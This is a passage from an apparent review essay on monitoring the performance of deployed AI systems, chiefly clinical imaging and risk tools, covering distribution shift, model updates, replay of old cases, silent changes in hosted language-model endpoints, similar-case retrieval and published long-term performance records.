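The three parts call for different remedies. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had jobs, using only data on people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. Their method attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar cases, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another version, the training data covered all ages but overrepresented young people. More of the loss then came from familiar cases, and giving older people more weight in training raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

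A third test shows how the method can mislead. A model trained in West Virginia correctly classified 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between features and outcomes. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent change was really a difference in case mix that the original data didn't record. A clinic that doesn't record breast density could make the same mistake.

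An average can also hide a serious decline in one group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore tests whether either kind of shift has made performance unacceptably worse in any sizeable subgroup.

### When the data fit more than one cause

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out that infinitely many explanations fit a given change without assumptions about what stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A music streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. One month, recorded listening drops sharply. If subscribers are really listening less, more of them will leave. But the software may instead have failed to match some subscribers with their listening records and filled in zeros, and those subscribers are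 no more likely to leave than before.

The researchers simulated both causes and used two methods to estimate the model's F1 without the new outcomes. One method assumed that the subscribers had changed, and the other assumed that only the recording had changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1.

| What really happened | Assuming no change in F1 | Assuming the subscribers changed | Assuming the recording changed |
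|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When the assumption was false, or when both causes were at work, the method's estimate was worse than if the researchers had assumed that nothing had happened.

Leest and colleagues recommend logging the steps that produce the data, such as whether each match succeeded. The service can then reproduce a known failure on older data with known outcomes and measure how much harm it does. In their tests, representing both causes generally improved the estimates, but the faults were simulated. The method can also account only for logged failures.

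The figures can also change for reasons outside the software. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) imagine an online shop whose logs show fewer visits from young people. The shop should wait if it has run an advertising campaign aimed at older customers, retrain its model if a competitor has held a sale, and repair the software if an update has corrupted the data. A clinic can help identify the cause of a change by keeping a dated diary, alongside the record, of new machines, changes to its invitations and revised definitions.

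Even a good diary can't show which of two changes made on the same day affected the figures. If the clinic replaces its X-ray machine and updates its tool together, every film after that date reflects both changes. The clinic would learn more by making them a few months apart, or in a different order at different sites.

### When old entries count for a new version

An entry is evidence about the version of the system that produced it. It can also be evidence about a later version if that version would have given the same output.

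This is easy to check if only the threshold has changed, because the clinic can apply the new threshold to the stored scores. Kelly and colleagues did the reverse by calculating what the old threshold would have produced in the later weeks of their study. If only the screen layout has changed, old entries still show how accurate the tool is, but readers may respond differently to the new layout, so the clinic has to start a new record of their decisions.

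If the supplier has retrained the model, a high rate of agreement between the old and new versions doesn't show that they classify cancers the same way. Among 10,000 films with 100 cancers, the two versions could agree on 99% of the films and disagree on every cancer.

A clinic with few new cases could include the old ones at a reduced weight. Suppose the old version found 90 of 100 cancers and the new one has found seven of ten. If five old cancers count as one new one, the pooled sensitivity is (18 + 7) / (20 + 10), or 83%, compared with 70% from the new cases alone. The weight is a guess about how similar the versions are. The clinic should choose it before seeing the new results, and publish the unpooled figure too.

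Regulators have to decide when a new version needs a new review. Until recently, updating a medical AI model in the United States or the European Union generally meant seeking approval again, according to González, Fuchs and colleagues in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). They cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data.

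In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which are meant to make updates easier. A manufacturer has to list the planned changes and say how it will make them and monitor the results. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes that follow it need no further approval. They can include retraining the model, making it work with new scanners, or adding a group of patients. A new intended use or a new kind of risk still requires a full review.

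A plan of this kind determines whether the manufacturer may release the new version, but not whether the old version's record applies to it. González and colleagues add that neither the FDA's guidance nor the EU's AI Act defines what counts as better or worse performance. They want manufacturers to specify this before approval, including what happens if an update helps some patients and harms others.

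### Replaying old cases

A clinic that has stored its inputs can run them through the new version and compare the results with known outcomes. This method, called replay, can provide years of evidence in a few days. Because both versions score the same cases, a change in case mix can't explain any difference between them.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial tool that scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on the same 117,709 past Norwegian screening examinations. The table shows how many examinations got the top score.

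| Examinations | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Cancers found between screenings (200) | 90 | 89 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer (3,071) | 774 | 963 |
| All examinations (117,709) | 11,963 | 12,605 |

The totals combine movement in both directions. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to the top score and 11 dropped out of it. Of those found between screenings, 23 rose and 24 dropped. The new version therefore seems better at recognising cancers that radiologists also found, but there is no sign of improvement on those they missed. Larsen and colleagues warn that its effect on recalls is unknown, since replay can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

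Replay can make the new version look better than it is if its developers trained it on the same cases. Suppose they used 60 of a clinic's 100 past cancers, and the new version finds 59 of those and 34 of the other 40. Replay gives a sensitivity of 93%, but the 85% on the unused cancers is a better guide to future performance. Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing any woman whose images had been used to develop their AI. A clinic that sends its films to the supplier could limit replay to those taken after the supplier stopped collecting training data.

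Replay can also understate the new version's performance, because the old version influenced which outcomes became known. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the old version flagged 300 positives and missed about 100, of which only five became known. Suppose the new version flags 290 of the 300 and 60 of the 100 missed positives, including three of the five known ones.

| | Old version | New version |
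|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in the replay | 300 / 305 = 98% | 293 / 305 = 96% |
| True sensitivity | 300 / 400 = 75% | 350 / 400 = 88% |

The new version is much better but looks slightly worse, and 57 of its correct flags are counted as false alarms. A random audit of the cases that the old version cleared would correct this. The clinic also has to allow for events that staff prevented by acting on the old version's warnings. The Norwegian study largely avoided the problem because its outcomes came from ordinary screening by two radiologists.

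### Hosted models that change without notice

Some organisations classify documents with a language model that runs on another company's computers. Their software sends each document to a fixed address, called an endpoint, and gets back a label. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that the provider can retrain the model without notice, and can also change its safety rules or the systems around it, while the endpoint stays the same. The organisation may then get less accurate labels, answers in a format its software can't read, or refusals. It should record a refusal as an output, because dropping the case would hide the failure.

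Such changes can be abrupt. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models over 18 months on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. After an endpoint change in November 2024, one model's typical error shifted by nearly half an electronvolt within a day.

To find out how common changes are, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They sent a short prompt, such as the letter "x", and recorded the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages. They identified 37 probable changes on 29 endpoints. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of extra training. But it can't show whether a change made the model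 better or worse at any task. It also requires endpoints that provide the probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers could reach on one large marketplace do.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. They send random prompts three times each, with the model's randomness set to the minimum, and keep those that produce different answers. Even a tiny change in the model can noticeably change how often each answer appears.

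A hospital could combine this with a fixed set of documents that experts have labelled. The undecided prompts would reveal that something had changed, and the labelled documents would show whether accuracy had suffered. The hospital should also log its instructions to the model, the model's name and settings, and the time of every request, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises. If the language model supplies the ground truth for another tool, these checks can stop the hospital from blaming that tool for a change in the language model's labels.

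When a weekly test reveals a change, the hospital should start a new version in its record. It won't know which version produced the entries since the last normal test, so it should leave them out of both versions' figures.

Sometimes two versions of a system run at once. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded some of its Claude models' answers and went unnoticed for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being affected, there was about a 17% chance (0.84^10) that none of ten test requests would show the fault. Entries logged in the same minute could have come from effectively different versions, and the hospital's log had nothing to distinguish them.

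A hospital that runs its own copy of a downloadable model can keep the old version and try both on new cases before switching. With a hosted model, the provider may have withdrawn the old version before anyone notices the change, leaving the hospital with only the outputs it stored.

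## Using past cases to judge a new one

Procter and colleagues suggest using a system biography to judge new cases as well as to monitor the AI. A radiologist who isn't sure whether to believe the AI's mark on a film could look up how the AI did on similar films. They build on SMILY, an image search tool described in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019). SMILY helps pathologists find past patients' images that resemble a new one, together with the diagnoses. Searching a system biography would also show the AI's output for each past case, so the radiologist could see where the AI had been wrong.

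### From a new film to a local accuracy figure

The software first has to describe each case in numbers. It can use recorded facts, such as age and breast density, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. SMILY's embeddings have 128 numbers. Images that look alike tend to get similar numbers, so the software can retrieve the past images whose embeddings are closest to the new one's.

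The clinic keeps only the matches with a known ground truth and counts how many the tool classified correctly. Suppose there are 12 such matches and the tool classified 11 correctly. Its local accuracy is 11 / 12, or 92%, and its local error rate is 8%. The Wilson interval for the accuracy runs from 64.6% to 98.5%, so the tool's true error rate on such films might be as low as one in 67 or as high as more than one in three.

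The radiologist should also see the 12 films, because the total can mislead. The tool may have correctly left ten unmarked and marked the other two, only one of which showed cancer. If the tool has marked the new film, the relevant count is one right out of two, with an interval of 9% to 91%. The matches can also be a biased sample if doctors mostly check the films that the tool marks.

### Closer matches or more of them

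Accepting less similar films narrows the interval, but the figure then describes films unlike the new one. The table is for a hypothetical tool that is correct on 70% of films just like the new one and 95% of films in general. The last column combines the two kinds of error by adding their squares and taking the square root.

| Matches used | Tool's true accuracy on such films | Error from dissimilar films (points) | Typical error from chance (points) | Combined error (points) |
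|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72% | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 76% | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 200 | 84% | 14 | 3 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 93% | 23 | 1 | 23 |

Fifty matches work best here. A real clinic doesn't know the true figure of 70%, so it can't draw up this table, but it can test different numbers of matches on old cases. It treats each old case as new and estimates the tool's accuracy from earlier entries, once with each number of matches. It then checks which number gave the estimates that best predicted whether the tool was right.

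In practice, similarity tends to fall as a system retrieves more cases. *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system* (2009) reports that, in a search system for skin lesions, the share of retrieved images from the right diagnostic group typically drops as the number of retrieved images grows.

Another option is to give closer matches more weight. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) uses the ten nearest cases and gives a case at distance *d* the weight *w* = 2 / (2 + *d*). The rest of the weight goes to a 50% guess:

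estimated accuracy = average over the matches of [*w* × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5]

With 11 of 12 matches right, the estimate is 92% if all the matches are identical to the new case, 83% if all are at a distance of 0.5, and 71% if all are at a distance of 2. Pulling the estimate towards 50% makes sense for a yes-or-no question that people find hard. It would be too pessimistic for a tool that classifies 95% of films correctly, so a clinic might replace the 50% with the tool's overall accuracy.

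### When nothing matches

Procter and colleagues add that a search with no matches could mean that the new case is an outlier and the AI's output is less reliable. There is some evidence for this. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) trained an AI on curated images of pigmented skin lesions. It correctly diagnosed 76% of such images, but only 54% of photographs that patients had taken themselves, which included unpigmented lesions. Some of these photographs were also of poor quality, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

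*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) tested a related idea more directly, using a "trust score" that compares an AI's output with the known classes of nearby cases. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) defines the score as the distance to the nearest case of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest case of the class the AI chose. For example, if the AI classifies a film as cancer, and the nearest past film showing cancer is at a distance of 2 while the nearest healthy film is at 6, the score is 3. In the 2018 tests, the score separated right outputs from wrong ones consistently better than the AI's own confidence did.

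But a film at distances of 20 and 60 would also score 3, even though it resembles nothing in the record. A no-match warning therefore needs either a maximum distance or a minimum number of cases within a set distance. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes a hospital interface that uses a minimum number. It shows how often doctors chose a treatment plan for 100 similar patients, and makes no recommendation if they chose it for fewer than ten.

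The warning can fail to appear when it should. If the search uses only age, breast density and X-ray machine, it may find dozens of matches for a woman with a breast implant and show a reassuringly high local accuracy, even though none of the matched women has an implant. Embeddings can also miss important features. Pathologists using SMILY were surprised when it overlooked a feature critical to the diagnosis or emphasised an irrelevant one. If a clinic takes its embeddings from the tool's own neural network, the search may miss the same features as the tool.

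The warning can also be unwarranted. Suppose a search requires an exact match on ten independent yes-or-no features, each present in half the cases. Only one case in 1,024 will match, or about ten in a record of 10,000. With 20 features, a record of that size will almost never contain a match, even for an ordinary film. An outlier can also be easy to classify, such as a film showing an unusually large tumour.

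Sometimes there are many similar cases but their outcomes aren't known yet, for example just after a clinic replaces its X-ray machine. The software should report this separately from having no similar cases. Procter and colleagues would include the AI's training examples in the search, which would help show whether a case is unfamiliar to the AI. But the clinic should leave them out when calculating local accuracy, because the AI learned from their correct answers.

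A clinic can test the warning on its own record by comparing the tool's error rates between past cases that had no matches at the time and those that did.

### What similar cases do for doctors

Cai and colleagues asked 12 pathologists to assess six prostate images each. For three images they had an ordinary ranked list of similar cases. For the other three they had SMILY, which let them refine the search by cropping the image, picking out good examples, or moving a slider to ask for more or less of a feature such as fused glands. On scales of 1 to 7, they rated SMILY's examples as more useful (4.7 against 3.7) and the system as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). Their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two, although 72 readings were enough to detect only a large difference. If pathologists trust a system more but are no more accurate with it, the added trust is a doubtful benefit.

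Other experiments compared doctors working with and without a search tool. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used MRI scans. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation of chest CTs* (Röhrich and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) studied lung disease. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023) used images of skin lesions.

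| Study | Readers | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists | 63% | 74% |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists | 35% | 42% |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 trainee radiologists | 36% | 46% |
| *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval* | 9 volunteers | 62% | 85% |

The differences in the two lung studies could be due to chance. Rumberger and colleagues' result was only just statistically significant, and accuracy fell on nine of their 48 cases. Only three radiologists read each case with the tool and three without it. On three of the nine cases, two radiologists were right without the tool and none were right with it, which could be bad luck. But Rumberger and colleagues also worry that radiologists may treat a misleading match as strong evidence.

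In the largest experiment, Tschandl and colleagues recruited 302 people, mostly dermatologists, to diagnose skin lesions. Seeing similar images did not improve their accuracy, but seeing the AI's probability for each diagnosis raised it from 63.6% to 77.0%. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a case with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they looked at fewer of the images over time.

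Which cases the software shows also matters. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) gave 69 doctors 12 chest X-rays each. For some X-rays, the doctors saw the AI's diagnosis and four confirmed examples of that diagnosis.

| What doctors saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
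| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI's diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Doctors did badly on the X-rays in the right-hand column even without the AI, so these were probably harder, and the low figures don't prove that doctors relied too much on the AI. But the examples didn't protect doctors from the AI's errors. They illustrated only the diagnosis the AI had chosen. A search that ignored the AI's output might have found similar X-rays with a different diagnosis.

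### What an accuracy figure does

Doctors in these experiments were never told how often the AI had been right about similar cases. In other experiments, people have been shown an overall accuracy figure, with mixed results. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites a study in which people relied more on an AI whenever they saw its accuracy, even if it was 50% on a yes-or-no task. If radiologists react the same way, seeing a poor local accuracy figure could make them trust the tool more.

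People also judge an AI by its answers. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants had help from an AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time, but they were sometimes told the wrong one of these two figures. They agreed more often with the better AI even when they had been told it was the worse one. But when they had the better AI and were told its true accuracy, they were right only 65% of the time, though they could have reached 90% by always agreeing with it.

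*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap. Participants knew that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its answer, and was 48.8% when they also saw an explanation.

A record of the user's own performance might help with the comparison. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people each answer 20 questions about meals for diabetics, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with one of six aids. For 18 of them, the aid was a chart of their own past performance and the AI's. The abstract lists the chart among the aids that significantly improved accuracy, but the p-value in the results is 0.092, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. People also relied too much on the AI before they saw any aid. When the AI was wrong and their first answer had been right, they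 switched to a wrong answer 94 times out of 203.

*Who Should I Trust* has the closest test of a local figure, meaning one based on similar past cases, but the figure described the participant rather than the AI. In the experiment, 289 participants guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 20 guesses alone, and software turned these into a set of rules. For each new case, the software used the rules to predict the participant's answers to ten similar past cases, and from these it estimated how likely the participant was to be right. It compared this estimate with the confidence of the AI, which was right 70% of the time.

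| What participants saw | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer and confidence, and the participant's own estimated accuracy | 75.8% |
| AI's answer, but only after their own if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| AI's explanation, with its answer only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Only the 76.7% was significantly better than the 72.0% at the usual level. Participants in the last two groups also accepted significantly fewer of the AI's wrong answers than those who saw its confidence. Of the 59 who saw both estimates, 19 said they followed whichever was higher, and 15 said they ignored the estimate. A clinic might therefore do better to use local accuracy to decide when a radiologist should commit to an opinion first than to display it as a number.

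### Searching the record in a meeting

Procter and colleagues think the record could be especially useful in multidisciplinary team meetings, where radiologists, pathologists, nurses and other staff agree on a cancer patient's treatment. One radiologist may remember the tool's false marks along the edges of films, while another remembers a cancer that began as such a mark. A shared search would show them both the same cases and a count of them. The team could also see how others had handled those cases and challenge the choice of matches.

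Everyone in the room would need to understand how to read the record competently, including that 11 out of 12 is weak evidence. Procter and colleagues leave open whether the person presenting the case or the software should explain this.

The person presenting could also keep changing the search until the results supported their view. Suppose the tool is right about 75% of similar films. A search that returns 12 of them has a 16% chance of showing at least 11 correct classifications. After five searches with no films in common, the chance that at least one shows 11 or more is 58%. Real searches would overlap, which lowers the chance, but someone who wants a particular result can also choose settings that favor it.

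Users should be allowed to change the search, because they need to do so when the software has matched on the wrong feature. Cai and colleagues found no sign that refining the search led to worse decisions, but they warn of confirmation bias, and one pathologist in their study worried about "putting in my subjective interpretation hoping to get that response back". They suggest that software could point out searches the user hasn't tried, or highlight results that favour a different diagnosis. A clinic could also run one search with fixed settings for every case and log any later searches in the entry, so that people at the meeting could see if a reassuring 11 out of 12 came from the fifth attempt.

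## What the records of deployed systems have shown

Most of the clinics described so far are imaginary, because few organisations have published a record that links a deployed system's outputs to what happened later. One of the longest such records, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, July 2026), followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after staff began using them. The ground truth came from routine clinical records, typically one day to eight weeks after the prediction.

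| System | Predictions | Ground truth | AUROC before use | AUROC, first six months | AUROC after that | Calibration slope at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 1,240,000 | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 410,000 | Doctors' diagnosis of sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 96,000 | Confirmed diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
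| D: risk from CT and MRI scans | 68,000 | Adverse outcome within 30 days | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

AUROC, which measures how well a system ranks patients by risk, fell in all four, though in system C the fall was small enough that it may be chance. The calibration slope fell everywhere. It comes from fitting this line to the predictions and outcomes:

log-odds of actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of predicted risk

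A perfectly calibrated system has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out. In its later months, system A had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted the slope and intercept together, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had one of about 8%. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen a much less worrying change.

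Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declines earlier and more consistently than ranking. This fits systems A and B well but system D badly, because D's AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when the interval for its calibration slope still included 1.

Some of the decline may have occurred because the systems helped staff prevent events. Systems A and B prompt staff to act, and treatment that prevents events among high-scoring patients makes high predictions look too high, which is the pattern in the table. Systems C and D send no alerts and stayed better calibrated. Kopanitsa acknowledges that treatment can distort later labels, but didn't measure how much it did so here. The prediction counts also overstate the amount of evidence a little, because System A's 1.24 million predictions concern 105,000 patients, or about 12 per patient, and so are far from independent.

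### What leaving out retrained systems does to the result

Kopanitsa excluded any system whose developers retrained it, moved its threshold or changed its intended use during the study. This makes the figures easier to interpret, because a change in them can't be due to a new version. But the study therefore describes only systems that stayed unchanged for a year and a half or more.

Excluding retrained systems could bias the result in either direction. If hospitals retrain systems that are failing, the remaining four perform better than average, but if retraining is a sign of good upkeep, the four are the neglected ones. Either way, the study can't show whether maintenance would have prevented the decline, and four unmaintained systems at one organisation are not enough evidence for its suggestion that fragility can be a "structural property" of clinical AI.

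Some evidence on retraining comes from outside medicine. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors on four successive periods. The F1 score of a model that was not retrained fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. The best retrained model scored 0.22 in the last period, so retraining recovered less than a third of the loss. The experiment used past data, and a hospital system with different causes of drift might benefit more or less from retraining.

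### Systems that held steady

*A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) found no decline in the performance of a COVID-19 model over 19 weeks. The model estimates from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have the disease. In November 2020 the researchers connected it to the patient records of 12 hospitals in Minnesota. They counted a patient as positive if a PCR test within four weeks of the X-ray was positive, and they checked the notes by hand.

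| Images | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Sample of 27,424 or more | Above 0.95 |
| Same hospital group, July 2020 | 7,005 | 0.80 |
| Indiana University's hospitals | 10,002 | 0.76 |
| Emory University's hospitals | 2,002 | 0.72 |
| In use, first week | 683 | 0.70 |
| In use, weeks 8 to 19 | 5,335 | 0.70 |

The researchers call the figure from the public collections unrealistic. The positive and negative images came mostly from different hospitals and years, so a model could score well just by recognising where an image came from.

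The AUROC had already fallen from 0.80 to 0.70 in the first week of use, so a difference in patients is a more likely explanation than gradual drift. Once the model was in use, the researchers counted only patients whose COVID-19 status was negative or unknown at the time of the X-ray. The July images were not restricted in this way, so they probably included more people who were already seriously ill, and the model was better at recognising severe disease.

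After that first drop, the model seems to have been stable. Sun and colleagues split the later images into four consecutive groups, which had AUROCs of 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. But weeks 8 to 19 included only 258 positives, or about 65 per group, and each group's interval extended at least 0.06 either way, so a decline of 0.05 could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers didn't analyse weeks 2 to 7.

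The share of positives fell from 20.4% in the first week to 4.8% in the later period, so the model's precision probably fell even though its AUROC didn't.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on medical AI after development, describes another stable system, a Dutch tool that helps doctors decide whether a blood culture is worthwhile. In a 2023 study, Schinkel and colleagues ran the tool silently on live data and tracked its accuracy along with admissions, the mix of patients and the share of cultures that were positive or contaminated. The tool's performance stayed stable even though the clinical context changed.

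The same review includes a study by Kore and colleagues (2024), who found clinically meaningful drift in medical images without an obvious fall in overall performance. A hospital that retrained its tool at every sign of data drift would sometimes retrain one that still worked.

Other favourable results are single measurements, so they show that a system worked in use but not that it kept working. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* reports one such result.

 

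The paper's pneumonia detector sorted chest X-rays at a national COVID-19 screening facility and had an AUROC of 0.95 on live images. The Minnesota model's AUROC was much lower, at 0.70, but its task was different. Two senior radiologists provided the detector's ground truth, so it had to find what an expert can see. The Minnesota model had to predict the result of a laboratory test, and some people with COVID-19 have X-rays that look normal.

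### Epic's sepsis model

In a well-known 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers evaluated Epic's deployed sepsis model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital over about ten months. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two thirds of those with sepsis, and about one flag in eight was correct.

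The study showed that the developer's figure didn't hold at this hospital. People often cite it as an example of drift, but it had no earlier figure from the same hospital, so it can't show that the model got worse. The result mattered because the model was already in wide use. Conteh and colleagues write that sepsis tools without enough outside validation have caused alert fatigue, which makes clinicians less responsive when a patient really is deteriorating.

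Epic revised the model the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A newer version scored higher in the evaluations mentioned earlier, but some of that improvement may come from different patients and definitions of sepsis.

### Imaging tools and their false alarms

Brain haemorrhage detectors have some of the largest records. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies in real clinical conditions that found sensitivities of 92% to 98.1% and specificities of 89.7% to 96%. Its own comparison of three services in routine use found that the most sensitive one gave significantly more false alarms.

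Fracture detectors show the same thing more clearly. *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* reports an evaluation of three commercial products on 1,500 sets of X-rays from emergency patients, 23.7% of which showed a fracture. The last two columns of the table are derived from those figures.

| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fractures found per 1,000 sets | False alarms per 1,000 sets |
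|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartUrgence | 90.2% | 92.5% | 214 | 57 |
| Rayvolve | 92.6% | 70.4% | 219 | 226 |
| BoneView | 91.3% | 90.5% | 216 | 72 |

The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance, but one product gave about four times as many false alarms as another. A hospital that chose by sensitivity alone would have picked the product whose false alarms wasted the most doctors' time.

The rate of false alarms can also vary within a single product. El Arab and colleagues note that in the American record of head scans described earlier, the rate depended partly on the scanner's manufacturer and on artefacts in the images. Developers can also change the rate on purpose. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a newer version of a haemorrhage detector that had lower specificity than the first because its developers wanted to miss as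 few haemorrhages as possible. Of the scans it cleared, 99.2% were free of haemorrhage. Someone who saw only the fall in specificity might have thought the detector was failing.

Accuracy figures don't capture some failures. El Arab and colleagues summarise a 2026 report by Cook and colleagues on radiology AI that a hospital system had built for itself. Its staff tracked technical faults, user complaints and routing failures, in which scans didn't reach the right software. They responded by changing the routing rules and replacing models. A record that begins only when the AI produces an output would have left out the misrouted scans.

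Thomas and colleagues' 2023 study of a tool that assesses skin lesions, also in the review, may be the published work most similar to a system biography. Consultants gave a second reading, and the team looked for missed cancers, tracked patients who came back, investigated the causes of errors and compared software versions.

### Payment fraud, where outcomes are plentiful

A payment company can collect more outcomes in a month than a breast screening clinic does in years. But investigators have time to check only a small number of alerts, and the labels for most transactions come later (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*).

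Monthly figures can vary far more than any in the medical studies. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares new methods with an online payment business's existing system. With thresholds that caught 80% of the fraud, the existing system's precision was 61% in April and 19% in May. For each fraud it caught, it flagged 0.6 legitimate payments in April and 4.2 in May. With this much data, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but a change in the amount of fraud could explain some of it.

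Late labels can make correct fraud flags look like false alarms, whereas in screening the tool's misses are the last to come to light. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a method that flagged users of an online platform. On one day, about 17% of the users it flagged were known fraudsters, but many of the others had no label yet. The platform had deactivated all 20 accounts that the researchers followed up, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. The method's true precision was therefore probably much higher than 17%.

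*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports five months of results from a model designed to detect customers misusing a security product. Investigators checked 173 of its alerts and 1,925 from an older set of rules. The model's precision was 13.3%, with an interval of 9% to 19%, compared with 3.7% for the rules. The model also raised 57.6% fewer alerts. If the checked alerts were typical, every 100 alerts from the rules included about four real cases, while the model raised 42 alerts that included between five and six. This is a clear improvement, but the investigators checked only alerts, so nobody knows how much abuse both methods missed.

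### How much evidence there is

El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 1,214 records, about half of them duplicates. Only 18 studies met their criteria, and few of those monitored a system in live use. The rest tested systems silently, studied methods of monitoring, checked models at other hospitals or looked at how organisations manage AI. Most came from rich countries, and radiology was the most common field. None was a trial of whether monitoring improves patients' outcomes.

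There is somewhat more evidence than the review found. It didn't systematically search preprints, regulators' databases or companies' own reports. The 18 studies don't include the Minnesota study or Kopanitsa's, which appeared after the search ended.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. A hospital that abandons a tool after two bad months has no long record to publish, and companies can choose which results to release. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) used a good design, a random sample of head scans from 44 British hospitals. But four of the seven authors worked for Qure.ai, the software's maker, and the other three for the company that used it. This doesn't make their figures wrong, but neither company had much reason to publish a bad result.

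Independent researchers have the opposite incentive. A widely used tool that fails gets more attention than one that works as advertised, and a paper reporting two years of unchanging figures is less interesting. Single accuracy figures from live use are therefore probably too favourable on average, while long records may over-represent decline. Nobody can check either guess without knowing what went unpublished. Kopanitsa had to keep the four systems anonymous to protect the organisation's confidentiality, so even a hospital using one of those products can't learn from that product's record.

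### Findings that recur and findings from one place

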